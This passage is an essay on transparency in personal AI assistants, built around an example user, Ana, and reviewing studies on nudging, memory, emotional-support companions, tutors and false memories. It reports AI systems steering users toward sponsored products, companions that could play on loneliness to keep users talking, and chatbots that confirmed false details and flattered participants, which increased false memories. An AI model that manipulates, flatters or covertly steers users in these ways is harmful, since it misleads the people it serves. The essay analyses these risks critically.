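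Some writers believe this kind of influence amounts to a new form of thinking. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic *System 1* thinking from slow, deliberate *System 2*. The position paper *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) draws on Chiriatti and colleagues' proposal of a *System 0*, in which AI filters information and shapes options before a person begins to think consciously. The paper concludes that conventional oversight can't reach this level.

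Software does choose what people see before they think about it, as search pages show, but there is no direct evidence that this is a distinct mode of cognition. Gutoreva and colleagues concede that System 0 is a theoretical proposal "awaiting direct empirical validation", and that making their concepts measurable remains an open challenge. Their examples, which include predictive text, mood-tracking apps and Spotify's yearly listening summaries, suggest that software can affect how people see themselves, but a theory without a System 0 could explain them just as well.

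The bookshop experiment roughly indicates how much the order of options matters. When sponsored books came first with neutral descriptions, 26.8% of people chose one, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Instructing the AI to persuade raised this by another 34 points, through text that people read before they chose. Most of the effect therefore came while people were considering their options, even if they didn't recognise it. It is hard to see what result would count against System 0 if the term also covers flat descriptions of other books shaping the options beforehand, as a supporter could argue.

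The conclusion about oversight doesn't follow either. If an assistant drops a job notice from Ana's summary, the omission happens in the company's software, which can log it. An auditor could inspect that log far more easily than anything in Ana's mind.

### Disclosure and consent

People who still follow a nudge after the company discloses it may be happy with it, or they may not have taken in the disclosure. Salvi and colleagues have some evidence on which is more likely. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead, and between 30 and 39% kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the choice again.

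The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it at first. Most people stood by their choice, but they could only swap the book for money, so the result doesn't show that they would have picked the same book from an unbiased assistant.

The fall was just as large among people who had already seen the warning and labels. If the labels had fully informed them, the later explanation should have changed fewer minds. The explanation may also have had a stronger effect because it presented the experiment as a study of manipulation. Either way, Ana's decision to follow labelled advice would be weak evidence that she had consented to being steered.

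This experiment tested persuasive text, but disclosure may work differently for defaults and reminders. A default contains no argument for Ana to discount, and she might understand it completely yet leave it in place because changing it takes effort.

For routines, it makes more sense to ask for consent in advance and to name the aim. If Ana asks for a reminder to stop work at seven, the nudge serves a purpose she chose. A prompt to reopen the assistant in the evening serves the company at least as much as it serves her, and this conflict of interest matters especially in companion products. Agreeing to "helpful suggestions" shouldn't cover both kinds of nudge, and a company that later starts taking payment for suggestions should ask for consent again.

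### How memory narrows the answers

Options can also disappear without anyone trying to promote something. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured whether memory makes a model's answers less varied. They took 1,000 preferences from real conversations and, for each, wrote an open question about the same kind of choice in a different situation. For example, someone who likes Python for one task might ask which programming language to use for an unrelated one.

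Six models answered each question ten times, with no memory, with the full conversation history, or with one of five memory systems. Another model grouped the answers, putting two in the same class if a reader who had seen one would gain little from the other. The researchers then calculated the entropy of the classes:

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of the ten answers in class *j*. If ten runs suggested five kinds of training to Ana, twice each, H would be 2.32 bits. If eight runs suggested a management course and two suggested a mentor, it would be 0.72.

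The memory systems reduced entropy by 34.1% on average compared with no memory. All ten answers fell into one class for about 34% of the questions, up from about 6% without memory. When the models had the full history instead, entropy was about the same as with no memory. The narrowing therefore seems to come mainly from how the systems extract and retrieve preferences, not from the models having information about the user.

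Users could do little about the loss of variety in answers with memory. Asking for varied answers had hardly any effect. Rewording the question ten ways helped, but answers with memory were still less varied than answers without it. Longer histories reduced the loss but did not remove it.

Tan and colleagues selected questions that already had varied answers, and they tested research systems, not the memory built into products such as ChatGPT. Users may also want less variety, as when a vegetarian asks for recipes. But Ana sees only one answer at a time, so if she asks about the promotion on three days and gets the same advice, she may treat the repetition as confirmation, even though each answer may depend on the same travel note.

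### Recommending or extending the user's reasoning

Having the user think first can keep an assistant from setting the options. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants built on GPT-4o. RecommendAI suggested what to do when the user pressed a button. ExtendAI asked the user to write down a plan and the reasons for it, then returned the text with comments in bold that pointed out gaps and risks.

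The 21 participants, most of whom had investing experience, managed a simulated portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old. They chose among 31 exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares and trade like a single share. After one round without AI, each participant used both assistants, in random order. The researchers judged the decisions mainly by how well participants spread the money, since spreading it reduces risk.

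| Measure | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in countries held | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| Funds examined, of 31 | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Time spent | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Mental effort score | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| Confident before seeing the outcome | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing it | 43% | 67% |
| Preferred it overall | 11 people | 10 people |

People spread their money slightly better across countries with ExtendAI and across sectors with RecommendAI. Results varied far more between individuals than these averages did between assistants, and Reicherts and colleagues ran no significance tests, so the study doesn't establish that either assistant leads to better decisions. The differences in time and in funds examined are larger. People using RecommendAI took 45% of their trades directly from its suggestions, while 23% of the trades made with ExtendAI had not been in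 the person's original plan.

Some participants liked RecommendAI because it was quick and gave them new ideas, while others felt excluded from the decision. ExtendAI left more room for their own thinking, but some found its comments too general, and one admitted looking for sentences that confirmed his strategy.

Some participants also dismissed the advice as irrelevant because they wanted help reacting to recent news. The researchers had told both assistants to consider long-term growth and the spread of investments. A line stating this aim might have helped participants judge the advice.

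Ana could use the second approach by writing down why she wants to apply and what worries her before the assistant comments. If she didn't mention travel, the assistant might use the old note to ask how much travel the job involves, and she could answer or dismiss the question. This would take more time, which is reasonable for a decision about a promotion but not for choosing a restaurant. It would not protect her from a hidden commercial aim, because an operator could still tell the assistant to add caveats to every course except its partner's.

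## Emotional support

A hidden aim is harder to notice when an AI is comforting someone than when it is recommending something, because a person who is upset is usually not comparing options. An emotionally supportive system first infers how a person feels from their words, their voice or a sensor such as a heart-rate monitor. It then chooses a response, such as comfort, a referral to a human, or *reappraisal*, which means helping the person see the situation differently. Finally, it updates its model of the person for next time.

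Ana's assistant has already taken the first step by rating her recent messages as low in mood. Removing that rating didn't change the advice about her promotion, but the rating could still affect which films the assistant suggests, how gently it words bad news, and whether it tells her to talk to someone.

### What to show at each step

| Step | What Ana should be able to see | Example |
|---|---|---|
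| Inferred state | The guess, how sure the system is, and the messages behind it | "Possibly low, based on three messages from Monday and Tuesday" |
| Technique | What the assistant is doing, in ordinary words | "Looking for another way to see what your manager said" |
| Aim | What the technique is for | "To help you feel calmer before tomorrow's meeting" |
| Human involvement | What triggers it, who that person is and what they receive | "If you mention harming yourself, the assistant shows a crisis line. It contacts nobody" |
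| Update | What the system saves, and for how long | "Had a hard week. Deleted after 30 days" |

Ana needs the fourth item before she is in trouble. If she doesn't know whether anyone else will read what she writes, she may hold back something a human should hear, or reveal something she would have kept to herself.

The company can show the first item only if the run record includes the rating. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Artificial Emotion* that systems using emotion-like variables to direct their own behaviour become more transparent only if people can observe those variables.

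### How PAIR inferred emotions

*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion called PAIR and a 14-day study of it. The user describes an event by typing or speaking, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, estimates on nine-point scales how pleasant the feeling is (*valence*), how activated the person is (*arousal*) and how much in control they feel (*dominance*). The software transcribes speech first, so the model never receives the tone of voice.

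The researchers first compared four prompts for making these estimates. In the first, they asked the model for the emotion directly. In the second, they had it work through *cognitive appraisal*, which covers what the event meant to the person, what they had wanted and expected, and how well they could cope. The third followed an account of how the brain processes emotion, and the fourth combined the second and third.

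Three researchers each supplied ten real events from their own lives or those of people close to them, and attached each event to an invented character. They then ranked the outputs without knowing which prompt produced them. They ranked the appraisal prompt's output above the simple prompt's in 84% of direct comparisons, and the combined prompt's output above the simple prompt's in 78%.

The raters' majority choices split evenly between those two prompts, with 15 events each. The majority preferred the appraisal prompt for 14 of the 17 events with a single cause, and the combined prompt for 12 of the 13 events with several interacting parts. On simple events, the combined prompt tended to add unsupported links to the character's past. An assistant could make the same error with Ana if it used her old remark about travel to explain one bad Tuesday.

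PAIR therefore chooses between the two prompts based on the event's structure. This rule matched the raters' judgments on 26 of the 30 events, but the researchers had derived it from those same events. The raters were also few and belonged to the team that built the system.

### What happened over two weeks

Nineteen adults in the United States, aged 18 to 33 and not in psychological treatment, completed 1,093 sessions with PAIR. They rated their feelings before PAIR gave any interpretation, so its estimate could not influence their ratings.

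| Estimate | Correlation with the person's own rating | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| Dominance | 0.54 | 1.30 |
| Arousal | 0.24 | 1.65 |

A correlation of 1 would mean the estimates rose and fell exactly with people's own ratings, and 0 would mean no such relationship. PAIR was fairly good at telling pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones but poor at judging how worked up someone was. The elaborate prompts helped only a little, since the same model reached 0.64 for valence without them.

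Eight participants said that PAIR recognised the general feeling but misjudged its strength. "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad," one explained. Another began softening her wording to keep PAIR from exaggerating her emotions, so its errors were changing the evidence it worked from.

Participants nevertheless felt understood, rating PAIR 5.45 out of 7 on average. These ratings had almost no relationship with the size of its errors. The ratings varied little, which makes a relationship harder to detect, but companies shouldn't treat users feeling understood as proof that a system's inferences are right. Participants said they felt understood because of PAIR's questions and because it acknowledged their emotions before offering advice.

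Valence rose by an average of 1.34 points in sessions that began with a low mood and hardly changed in sessions that began with a good one. Because bad moods often lift without help and nobody used an alternative such as a private journal, the study can't show how much of the rise PAIR caused.

Over the two weeks, participants wrote less, and their average rating of PAIR's helpfulness rose slightly, from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. Some liked that it kept up with their lives. One had begun visiting a café after work instead of going straight home, and PAIR later mentioned the change and praised it. But 12 participants said it forgot earlier context, and one found that it kept treating occasional activities from the first interview as regular habits.

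### Whether users could correct PAIR

Participants saw PAIR's interpretation of their emotions but never its numerical estimates. They could submit a correction only after rating its understanding at 4 or below, so they had no formal way to correct a small mistake in an otherwise good conversation. They wrote corrections in 4% of sessions. Of the 37 that concerned PAIR's own mistakes, 15 were about the emotion or tone, eight about the situation, eight about memory and six about the kind of support.

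Six participants said PAIR had taken their feedback into account. Nine said their corrections didn't last or that they had eventually stopped correcting it. One said PAIR accepted a clarification but "later it would forget again".

The design of its memory may be part of the reason. After each evening session, a smaller model summarised the day in at most 150 words, covering recurring worries, the results of earlier advice and the user's corrections. A summary that short could easily omit a correction, although the researchers didn't test this explanation. They recommend showing users each memory with its date and source conversation, letting them edit it, and separating what the person said from what the system concluded. They also recommend that when a user corrects a memory, the system update any summaries that rely on the old version.

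### What LifeSide measures

Developers are more likely to build such controls if the tests they use reward them. *LifeSide* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a large test of long-term digital companions. It uses 2,000 invented people, each with two to three years of events and conversations written by language models, and covers memory, understanding of the user, privacy and emotional support.

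In the emotional support part, the companion talks to a simulated user who has hidden thoughts as well as visible messages. A judging model reads both and scores the companion from 0 to 5 on six qualities:

- empathy
- identifying the cause of the distress
- fitting the support to the person
- helping the person regulate the emotion
- respecting their choices
- working with them

No system averaged more than 37% of the available points, though several of the models were small and developers have since released stronger ones. Adding a memory system to GPT-5-mini improved its score for identifying why someone is upset but lowered its score for helping people regulate their emotions. With Mem0, for example, the first score rose from 0.85 to 1.07 and the second fell from 1.52 to 0.94.

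The six qualities don't include inspectability. The scoring guide comes closest under "working with them", where a reply earns 4 points if it "invites the user's preference or correction". A companion could earn those points without revealing what it had inferred, and the guide has no check for whether a correction carries over into later conversations. Such a check would be fairly easy to add. The simulated user could reject an inferred feeling, and the judge could look for whether the correction holds over the next ten sessions.

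### When Ana says she is not low

LifeSide's judge can check whether a companion has read someone correctly because a model wrote down the person's thoughts in advance. Ana's feelings have no such record. She could show that the travel note was wrong by pointing to her original message, but if she says she isn't feeling low, no document can show whether she is right.

A user is the best source on her own feelings, but not a perfect one, because people hide distress and sometimes fail to notice it. Fourteen of PAIR's 19 users described times when it had inferred a feeling or its cause without their naming the emotion, and some valued this. LifeSide, a test for AI companions, gives credit for responding to distress the user has not stated. If a company trains its assistant to do well on such a test, the assistant may learn to discount users' statements that they are fine.

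It helps to separate three claims. The first is that Ana wrote that she was exhausted and couldn't face Monday, which can be checked in the chat log. The second is the assistant's conclusion that she was low, a guess that the company should be able to show and withdraw. The third is how she feels, and for ordinary purposes her answer should decide it.

The assistant should then stop using the rating to shape its advice, suggestions and tone. It should store her answer with the date and not draw the same conclusion again from the same messages. The date matters because an answer she gives on Tuesday may no longer be true in December. New messages may justify a new guess, which she should again be able to see and reject. The assistant must not treat her denial as a further sign of low mood, because then nothing she said could correct it.

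It would often be better for the companion to ask Ana how she feels than to draw its own conclusion. It could say, "You said you couldn't face Monday. Are you tired, or is something getting you down?" This shows Ana the evidence and lets her interpret it. Quan and colleagues suggest brief confirmations of this kind before a companion uses an inference in any guidance. They also warn that a companion's questions and interpretations can influence how people describe later experiences. If Ana read every morning that she seemed low, she might start to describe herself that way.

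Danger to life is an exception. If a user writes that she wants to die and then says she is fine, the assistant should still offer a crisis line, because an unnecessary phone number does her little harm. Contacting another person without her agreement could harm her seriously if the system is wrong, so it should require much stronger evidence and follow rules that she could read beforehand.

### When to explain

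A person in distress may not be able to use an explanation, and it could make things worse. The PAIR study didn't test this directly, but some participants found advice unwelcome while they were still venting. "Sometimes you just want something to listen to you," one said, adding that solutions could feel overwhelming. A list of what the AI inferred about their state and which techniques it used would probably be no more welcome. Learning that a kind sentence was part of a strategy might also feel cold.

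During the conversation, Ana therefore needs to know only that she is talking to a machine, how to reach a human, and whether anyone else is about to join or receive her messages. The rest of the explanation could go behind a small link and be offered again the next day. She should be able to open it right away, since some people are calmer when they know what is happening.

Many techniques still work when the person knows what they are for. The stronger objection, that naming a technique spoils it, may hold for some remarks, since few people would be comforted by being told that a remark was meant to validate their feelings. But therapists who use cognitive behavioural therapy openly teach their clients to question their own interpretations, so that the clients can do it alone. One PAIR user drank warm water and breathed deeply before an exam, and reported that it worked. Knowing the purpose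 probably wouldn't have prevented that.

Users may also recognise a technique without a label. Fourteen of the 19 said that some of PAIR's responses seemed generic or scripted. An experiment could test how much naming matters by giving everyone the same support and naming the technique to some people beforehand, to some afterwards and to others not at all. If a technique worked only when people were unaware of it, that would be a reason not to use it. Making someone feel guilty to stop them leaving might be one such technique.

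### Keeping people in the conversation

An AI companion that infers a user is lonely could use that inference to prolong a conversation. It might express disappointment when the user says goodbye, or send a message at the hour when the user tends to feel worst, and the user could mistake either for warmth. Li and colleagues report the sociologist Sherry Turkle's warning that emotional robots offer "companionship without friendship", and a related concern that machines could use emotion recognition to covertly influence people's decisions.

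PAIR and LifeSide both show how a developer could come to reward such tactics by accident, though neither shows how common they are in commercial products. Continued use was one of PAIR's design goals, because the system needs new information to personalise its support. Its conversations had a median length of under three minutes, and people didn't use it more often as the study went on. However, the study scheduled daily check-ins and paid participants for the days they completed, so this is weak evidence of how they would have used PAIR by choice.

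One participant felt that PAIR was "validating what I really wanted to hear", and later doubted the behaviour it had affirmed. A developer relying on ratings collected straight after each conversation would have counted those replies as successes. LifeSide's sixth quality includes whether a conversation creates a sustainable basis for further turns, but none of the six covers whether the companion lets the user stop talking to it.

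Ana can't tell from one affectionate message whether it was meant to keep her in the conversation. The company could label messages the assistant sends unprompted ("sent because you usually chat at this time") and state whether it trains or tests the assistant on how long users spend with it. An outside auditor could create accounts for simulated users in different moods, say goodbye many times from each and compare the replies. If the users who seemed lonely received more pleas to stay, the company would have to explain why.

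### What the law requires companies to disclose

In the European Union, an organisation that uses an emotion recognition system must tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and breaching it can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the organisation doesn't have to state the system's purpose. Ana also wouldn't learn from a bare notice which emotion the system had inferred, or from what.

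The rule may not cover Ana's assistant. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, explains that the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a recording of someone's face. Software that looked for sadness in Ana's face or voice would probably qualify, but software that rated her typed messages probably would not. PAIR might also fall outside the definition, because it turns speech into text before it infers anything. The Act prohibits emotion recognition systems in the workplace and in education, so an employer who supplied Ana's assistant could not have it read her mood from her face, but the prohibition might not cover reading it from her messages.

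California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The operator must say clearly that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that the operator must also have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services, and publish its details. The law firm ZwillGen notes that operators must measure suicidal thoughts using "evidence-based methods", so a simple keyword search is unlikely to be enough. Published protocols at least let people find out in advance when a companion will refer them to crisis services.

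On 10 September 2026, California replaced the part of SB 243 that dealt with children. The new law, SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents have sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that operators will have to notify parents in some cases when a child threatens self-harm. Operators must also assess risks before launch and periodically remind children that they are talking to AI.

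Under SB 1119, operators must by default limit children to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day and turn off their push notifications, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. They must also turn off memory between conversations, with some exceptions from the age of 16. Only a parent can change these defaults. An operator that doesn't check ages must give adults the same protections.

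China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Article 19 requires providers to give users a convenient way to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm Latham & Watkins says providers must also assess safety and report to the provincial authorities before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. An easy exit would help Ana end a conversation that plays on her mood. A report could alert authorities who could stop the practice, but it wouldn't show Ana that the system had rated her mood as low or let her dispute the rating.

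## Learning and remembering

Ana knows better than any system how she feels, but she can easily be wrong about what she has learned. Suppose she takes the management course, and the AI tutor in its budgeting unit explains percentages so clearly that she thinks she understands them, until she has to work one out alone. If the tutor keeps track of her answers, its estimate of what she has learned may be more accurate than her own, and she could benefit from seeing it.

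### Opening the tutor's estimate

A *learner model* is a tutor's estimate of what a student knows. In an *open learner model*, the student can see the estimate, and sometimes a teacher or parent can too. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (2018) describes several kinds. Students can look at a *scrutable* model but not change it. One example is TARDIS, a job interview coach that shows its assessment in pie charts, next to a timeline of the signals it detected and how it interpreted them. Students can register disagreement with a *negotiated* model and propose a change. They can change an *editable* model as they like.

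Opening the model has two purposes. It encourages students to assess themselves, and it lets them correct the tutor's mistakes.

Many tutors make their estimates by *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in the 1990s. The method assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't, and updates the probability that she knows it after each answer. Suppose the tutor starts with these numbers for Ana and percentage changes:

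- The probability that she already knows the skill is 0.40.
- If she knows it, the probability that she slips and answers wrongly is 0.10.
- If she doesn't know it, the probability that she guesses correctly is 0.20.
- If she doesn't know it yet, the probability that she learns it from this question is 0.15.

The tutor asks by what percentage a budget has grown if it rose from £40,000 to £46,000. Ana correctly answers 15%. She could have done so by knowing the skill or by guessing, so the tutor works out how likely the first explanation is:

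P(knows it, given a right answer) = (0.40 × 0.90) ÷ (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.36 ÷ 0.48 = 0.75

It then allows for the chance that she learned the skill from the question:

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 ≈ 0.79

If she had divided by the new budget instead of the old one and answered 13%, the same steps would have lowered the estimate from 0.40 to about 0.22.

"0.79" would mean little to most students. Charts can be hard to read too, and *TrueLearn* (2023) notes that different users may not understand a display equally well. The tutor could put the estimate in words:

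> You got today's budget question right, so you probably know how to work out a percentage change (about four chances in five). You can move on after one more right answer. If you guessed or had help, you can press "Don't count this answer".

The third sentence follows from the arithmetic. A second right answer would raise the estimate to 0.95, a common threshold for ending practice. If Ana presses the button, the estimate returns to 0.40 and she gets another question. If she could edit the model directly, she could raise the estimate to 0.95 and skip practice she needs.

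The software calculates the estimate from exactly these numbers, so this explanation is faithful, whereas an assistant's stated reasons may not be. The numbers may still be wrong for Ana, because developers usually fit them to the answers of many students, and she may guess more often than most.

### Whether students learn more

Some evidence suggests that open learner models help. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) reports that Long and Aleven found a positive effect in an algebra tutor designed to improve students' self-assessment. Porayska-Pomsta and Chryssafidou's preliminary evaluation of an interview coach also suggested that seeing the model improved users' interview skills and their view of themselves.

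It is less clear whether students benefit from negotiating the estimate as well as seeing it. *Toward Personalized XAI* mentions anecdotal evidence that students trusted a tutor more when they could not change its assessment, possibly because an assessment they could edit seemed less objective. A tutor could avoid this by showing Ana's own opinion next to its estimate and asking her more questions to settle the difference.

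Tutors built on language models may have no such estimate for students to inspect. *Evidence-Decision-Feedback* (2026) observes that these tutors are often designed to put flexible conversation ahead of an explicit learner model. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models alone are not enough for responsible tutoring in schools. According to *OmniEdu* (2026), ChatGPT's Study Mode and Khan Academy's Khanmigo guide students through a problem rather than simply giving answers. It is unclear how much students can see of what either tool has concluded about them.

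Ana could ask such a tutor for its estimate of what she knows, but its reply might not match whatever led it to choose her next question. If the tutor had a separate learner model, she could check the reply against it.

### When the reasoning is the exercise

Seeing an adviser's reasoning helps Ana judge the advice, but in a lesson she may be supposed to work out the reasoning herself. If the tutor shows every step of the budget problem, she can check its answer without learning how to solve the next problem.

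Even an explanation of the tutor's own behaviour can give the answer away. Suppose Ana answers 13% and the tutor asks, "Which budget did you start from?" If she presses "Why this question?", a full reply would tell her that she divided by the new budget instead of the old one, which she was about to find for herself. The tutor could instead say that the question is a hint about one step, and show the full reason after her next attempt. The tutor has no such reason to hide its estimate of her knowledge or the evidence for it.

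*From Substitution to Scaffolding* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *substitution*, in which AI replaces a student's effort, from *scaffolding*, in which AI supports it. The researchers analysed the first drafts of 49 student essays on whether using AI changes what it means to learn. The students had a median age of 17, came from three German-speaking schools in Switzerland, and wrote these drafts without AI.

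In 39 of the essays (80%), students linked relying on AI to thinking less. In 26 (53%), they named something AI could do to support thinking, such as asking questions, testing their recall or giving feedback without the solution. Only eight described AI that deepened their thinking.

The essays show what these students believe about AI, not how it affects their learning. Students writing an argument for school may also repeat arguments they have heard there. Favero and colleagues present the group as illustrative and don't generalise from it, but they do propose "scaffold, do not substitute" as a principle for any AI that mediates thinking. That seems too broad for Ana, who may want to learn percentages on Monday and just need a figure for a report on Tuesday. She should be able to choose whether the AI helps her learn or gives her the answer, and to see which setting is on.

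### What HelpCoach changed

Students who want a hint often don't ask for one. *HelpCoach* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) began with a study of 44 undergraduates learning web programming with a chatbot. Less than a quarter of their questions were specific, meaning that they identified both the piece of knowledge the student needed and the kind of help, such as a hint, an example or a check of their work. Students' ratings of their own questions did not match how specific the questions were.

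The chatbot also gave too much help. When students asked a specific question, it added other kinds of help in about two-thirds of cases, so a student who wanted a hint might get the whole solution.

HelpCoach is an addition to the chat window that rates each question with up to three stars. If a question is too vague, the student sees a template suggesting what to ask about and what kind of help to request. The researchers tested it with 40 students, all of whom had some training in asking good questions. Half then used HelpCoach during two programming tasks, and the other half used the chatbot alone. A week later, 30 students returned for another test and a third task without HelpCoach.

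| Measure | With HelpCoach | Chatbot alone |
|---|---|---|
| Specific questions, first task | 57.3% | 40.5% |
| Specific questions, second task | 65.4% | 33.9% |
| Gain in knowledge straight afterwards, of 6 points | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Gain remaining a week later | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Specific questions a week later, without HelpCoach | 43.7% | 32.1% |

The figures for specific questions count students' first drafts, before HelpCoach prompted any changes. The differences in the first two rows and in the knowledge retained after a week were statistically significant, but the other two were not.

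The result after a week is promising but uncertain. Seventeen of the 20 HelpCoach students returned, compared with 13 of the other 20, so the returning groups may have differed in ways that affected their scores. Students also took the same six-question multiple-choice test three times.

The reason for the benefit is also uncertain. Jin and colleagues had expected specific questions to produce more limited answers, leaving students more to work out, but HelpCoach students received no more limited answers than the others did. Perhaps deciding what to ask was useful, or perhaps the students made better use of the answers. The researchers say they have not established that more specific questions caused the better retention.

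The star rating works like a small open learner model, because it shows the student the system's judgement while she can still act on it. That judgement could be wrong, as the software agreed with human raters about 83% of the time on each part of the rating. One student complained that it marked "it" and "that" as vague when the previous message made clear what they referred to. Students could skip the template, and did so for 8% of their questions. A button for disputing the rating would also have given the researchers examples of its mistakes.

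### Forgetting whose idea it was

After working with an AI, people may not remember which ideas were their own. Psychologists use the term *source monitoring* for keeping track of where memories came from, including who said something and whether a person experienced it, heard it from someone else or inferred it. People judge a memory's source from the details they recall, such as what they saw, where they were, how they felt and how much effort the thought took, because they don't store a reliable label with each memory. When they recall little detail, they rely on how familiar the memory feels or how easily it comes to mind.

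Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested this with 184 people. Participants came up with short ideas for problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and said whether they had come up with each idea alone or with AI support.

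| Idea | Sentence | Correct about where the idea came from |
|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% |
| AI | Own | 37.7% |
| Own | AI | 64.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% |

When the AI had supplied the idea and participants had written the sentence, they identified the source of the idea correctly less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. They usually claimed the idea as their own. They seem to have inferred whose idea it was from who wrote the sentence, which would explain why they did better when both came from the same source. Participants also overestimated how many ideas they had attributed correctly.

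Ana could make the same mistake about her own past. If she reads "travel stresses you" under several pieces of advice, it may begin to feel like something she has always known about herself. The explanation includes the note so that she can correct it, but seeing it repeatedly could make the error harder to notice.

### False memories from conversations and pictures

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 200 people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery. Some then answered 25 questions on a form, to a chatbot with a fixed script or to a chatbot built on a language model. Five of the questions contained something false. One was about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The researchers had set up the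 language-model chatbot to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. When someone said there had been a camera by the car, it confirmed this, added details and praised their attention. A control group answered no misleading questions before the memory test.

| Questioning before the memory test | False memories, of five possible | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
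| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that confirmed answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The false details came from the researchers' questions, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary assistant would introduce one. It suggests that agreement and praise make people more likely to remember a false detail as true, since the rate of false memories was about ten points higher with the confirming chatbot than with the scripted one. The gap between the confirming chatbot and the control group narrowed from 25.6 points to 16.4 over the week, because the control group's errors increased.

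*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) used articles instead of a video. Each of the 180 participants read one article. Some then read an honest or misleading AI summary of it, while others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories, and talking with the honest chatbot did not have the same effect. According to the paper's abstract, the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that this increase was too small to rule out chance. The study tested memory only on the same day, and only for articles of no particular importance to the participants.

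Pictures can have a similar effect. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024), 200 people looked at 24 images. After another task, they saw the originals again, AI-edited versions, or AI-generated videos made from either. The edits included adding soldiers to a scene and removing signs of climate change. People who saw videos of the edited images had 2.05 times as many false memories of the originals as those who saw the originals twice, and were 1.19 times as confident in them. Since they had seen both versions, this looks like a failure of source monitoring, in which they remembered something they had seen but attributed it to the wrong occasion.

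These three experiments come from overlapping teams that include the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, and no independent group seems to have repeated them. *The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, 2026) did replicate the older finding behind them, that misleading information after an event changes what people report. Participants saw a car accident made in a video game, and some then received a witness statement with the wrong traffic sign. The misled participants reported the correct sign less often.

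The effect was smaller when participants had four options and bet points on their answers. So some of the errors in ordinary tests probably come from people reporting what they think the researchers want, without remembering it. Some errors in the chatbot experiments may have the same cause, especially when the chatbot had just praised the wrong answer. Loftus also co-wrote this replication, which did not involve AI.

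Changing a detail of a memory is also different from inventing a whole event. In the "Lost in the Mall" experiment, 25% of participants reported a false childhood memory of getting lost, and 35% did in a recent replication. Scientific American's *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* questions such figures, based on a closer look at the replication's data. For Ana, the more likely danger is a small change, such as one bad month of travel becoming a general dislike of travel.

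### What a recollection should carry

If an assistant helps Ana remember something, it should show her the original record and its date, and mark anything it has reconstructed.

| What the assistant supplies | What should come with it |
|---|---|
| Something Ana wrote | Her exact words, the date and a link to the conversation |
| Something another person told her | The name, the date and the message |
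| Something the assistant inferred | The label "inferred" and the messages behind it |
| A summary or an imagined scene | The label "reconstructed" and a link to the originals |
| An edited photograph | The original, the date of the edit and what changed |

The travel note would then read:

> On 4 February, you wrote: "Three trips this month have worn me out." (Open conversation) The assistant inferred on the same day that travel stresses you.

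Her own words come first so that she can compare the conclusion with them. They record only what she typed about the trips that day, and she may have been more tired or more cheerful than the message suggests. If the company has deleted the original, the display should show that nobody can check the note any more. Original photographs can be lost without any decision by the user. *Synthetic Human Memories* describes automatic filters that remove bystanders without keeping the original, which would matter if the picture later became evidence.

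Showing a label once may not be enough, because people can remember a picture and forget that it carried a warning. The label should appear every time the item does, and stay with it when Ana copies or shares it. Some writing tools already record where text came from. Zindulka and colleagues describe HaLLMark, which keeps a history of a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions. Researchers still need to test whether persistent labels prevent false memories.

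How the assistant asks questions also matters. If Ana wants to know how a meeting went last spring, it could ask what she remembers before showing its notes, and avoid questions that suggest an answer ("Was that when your manager criticised you?"). This would be tiresome if she only wanted the time of a train, but worthwhile if she were preparing a complaint against her employer, when a false detail could harm her or someone else.

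### When only one side remembers

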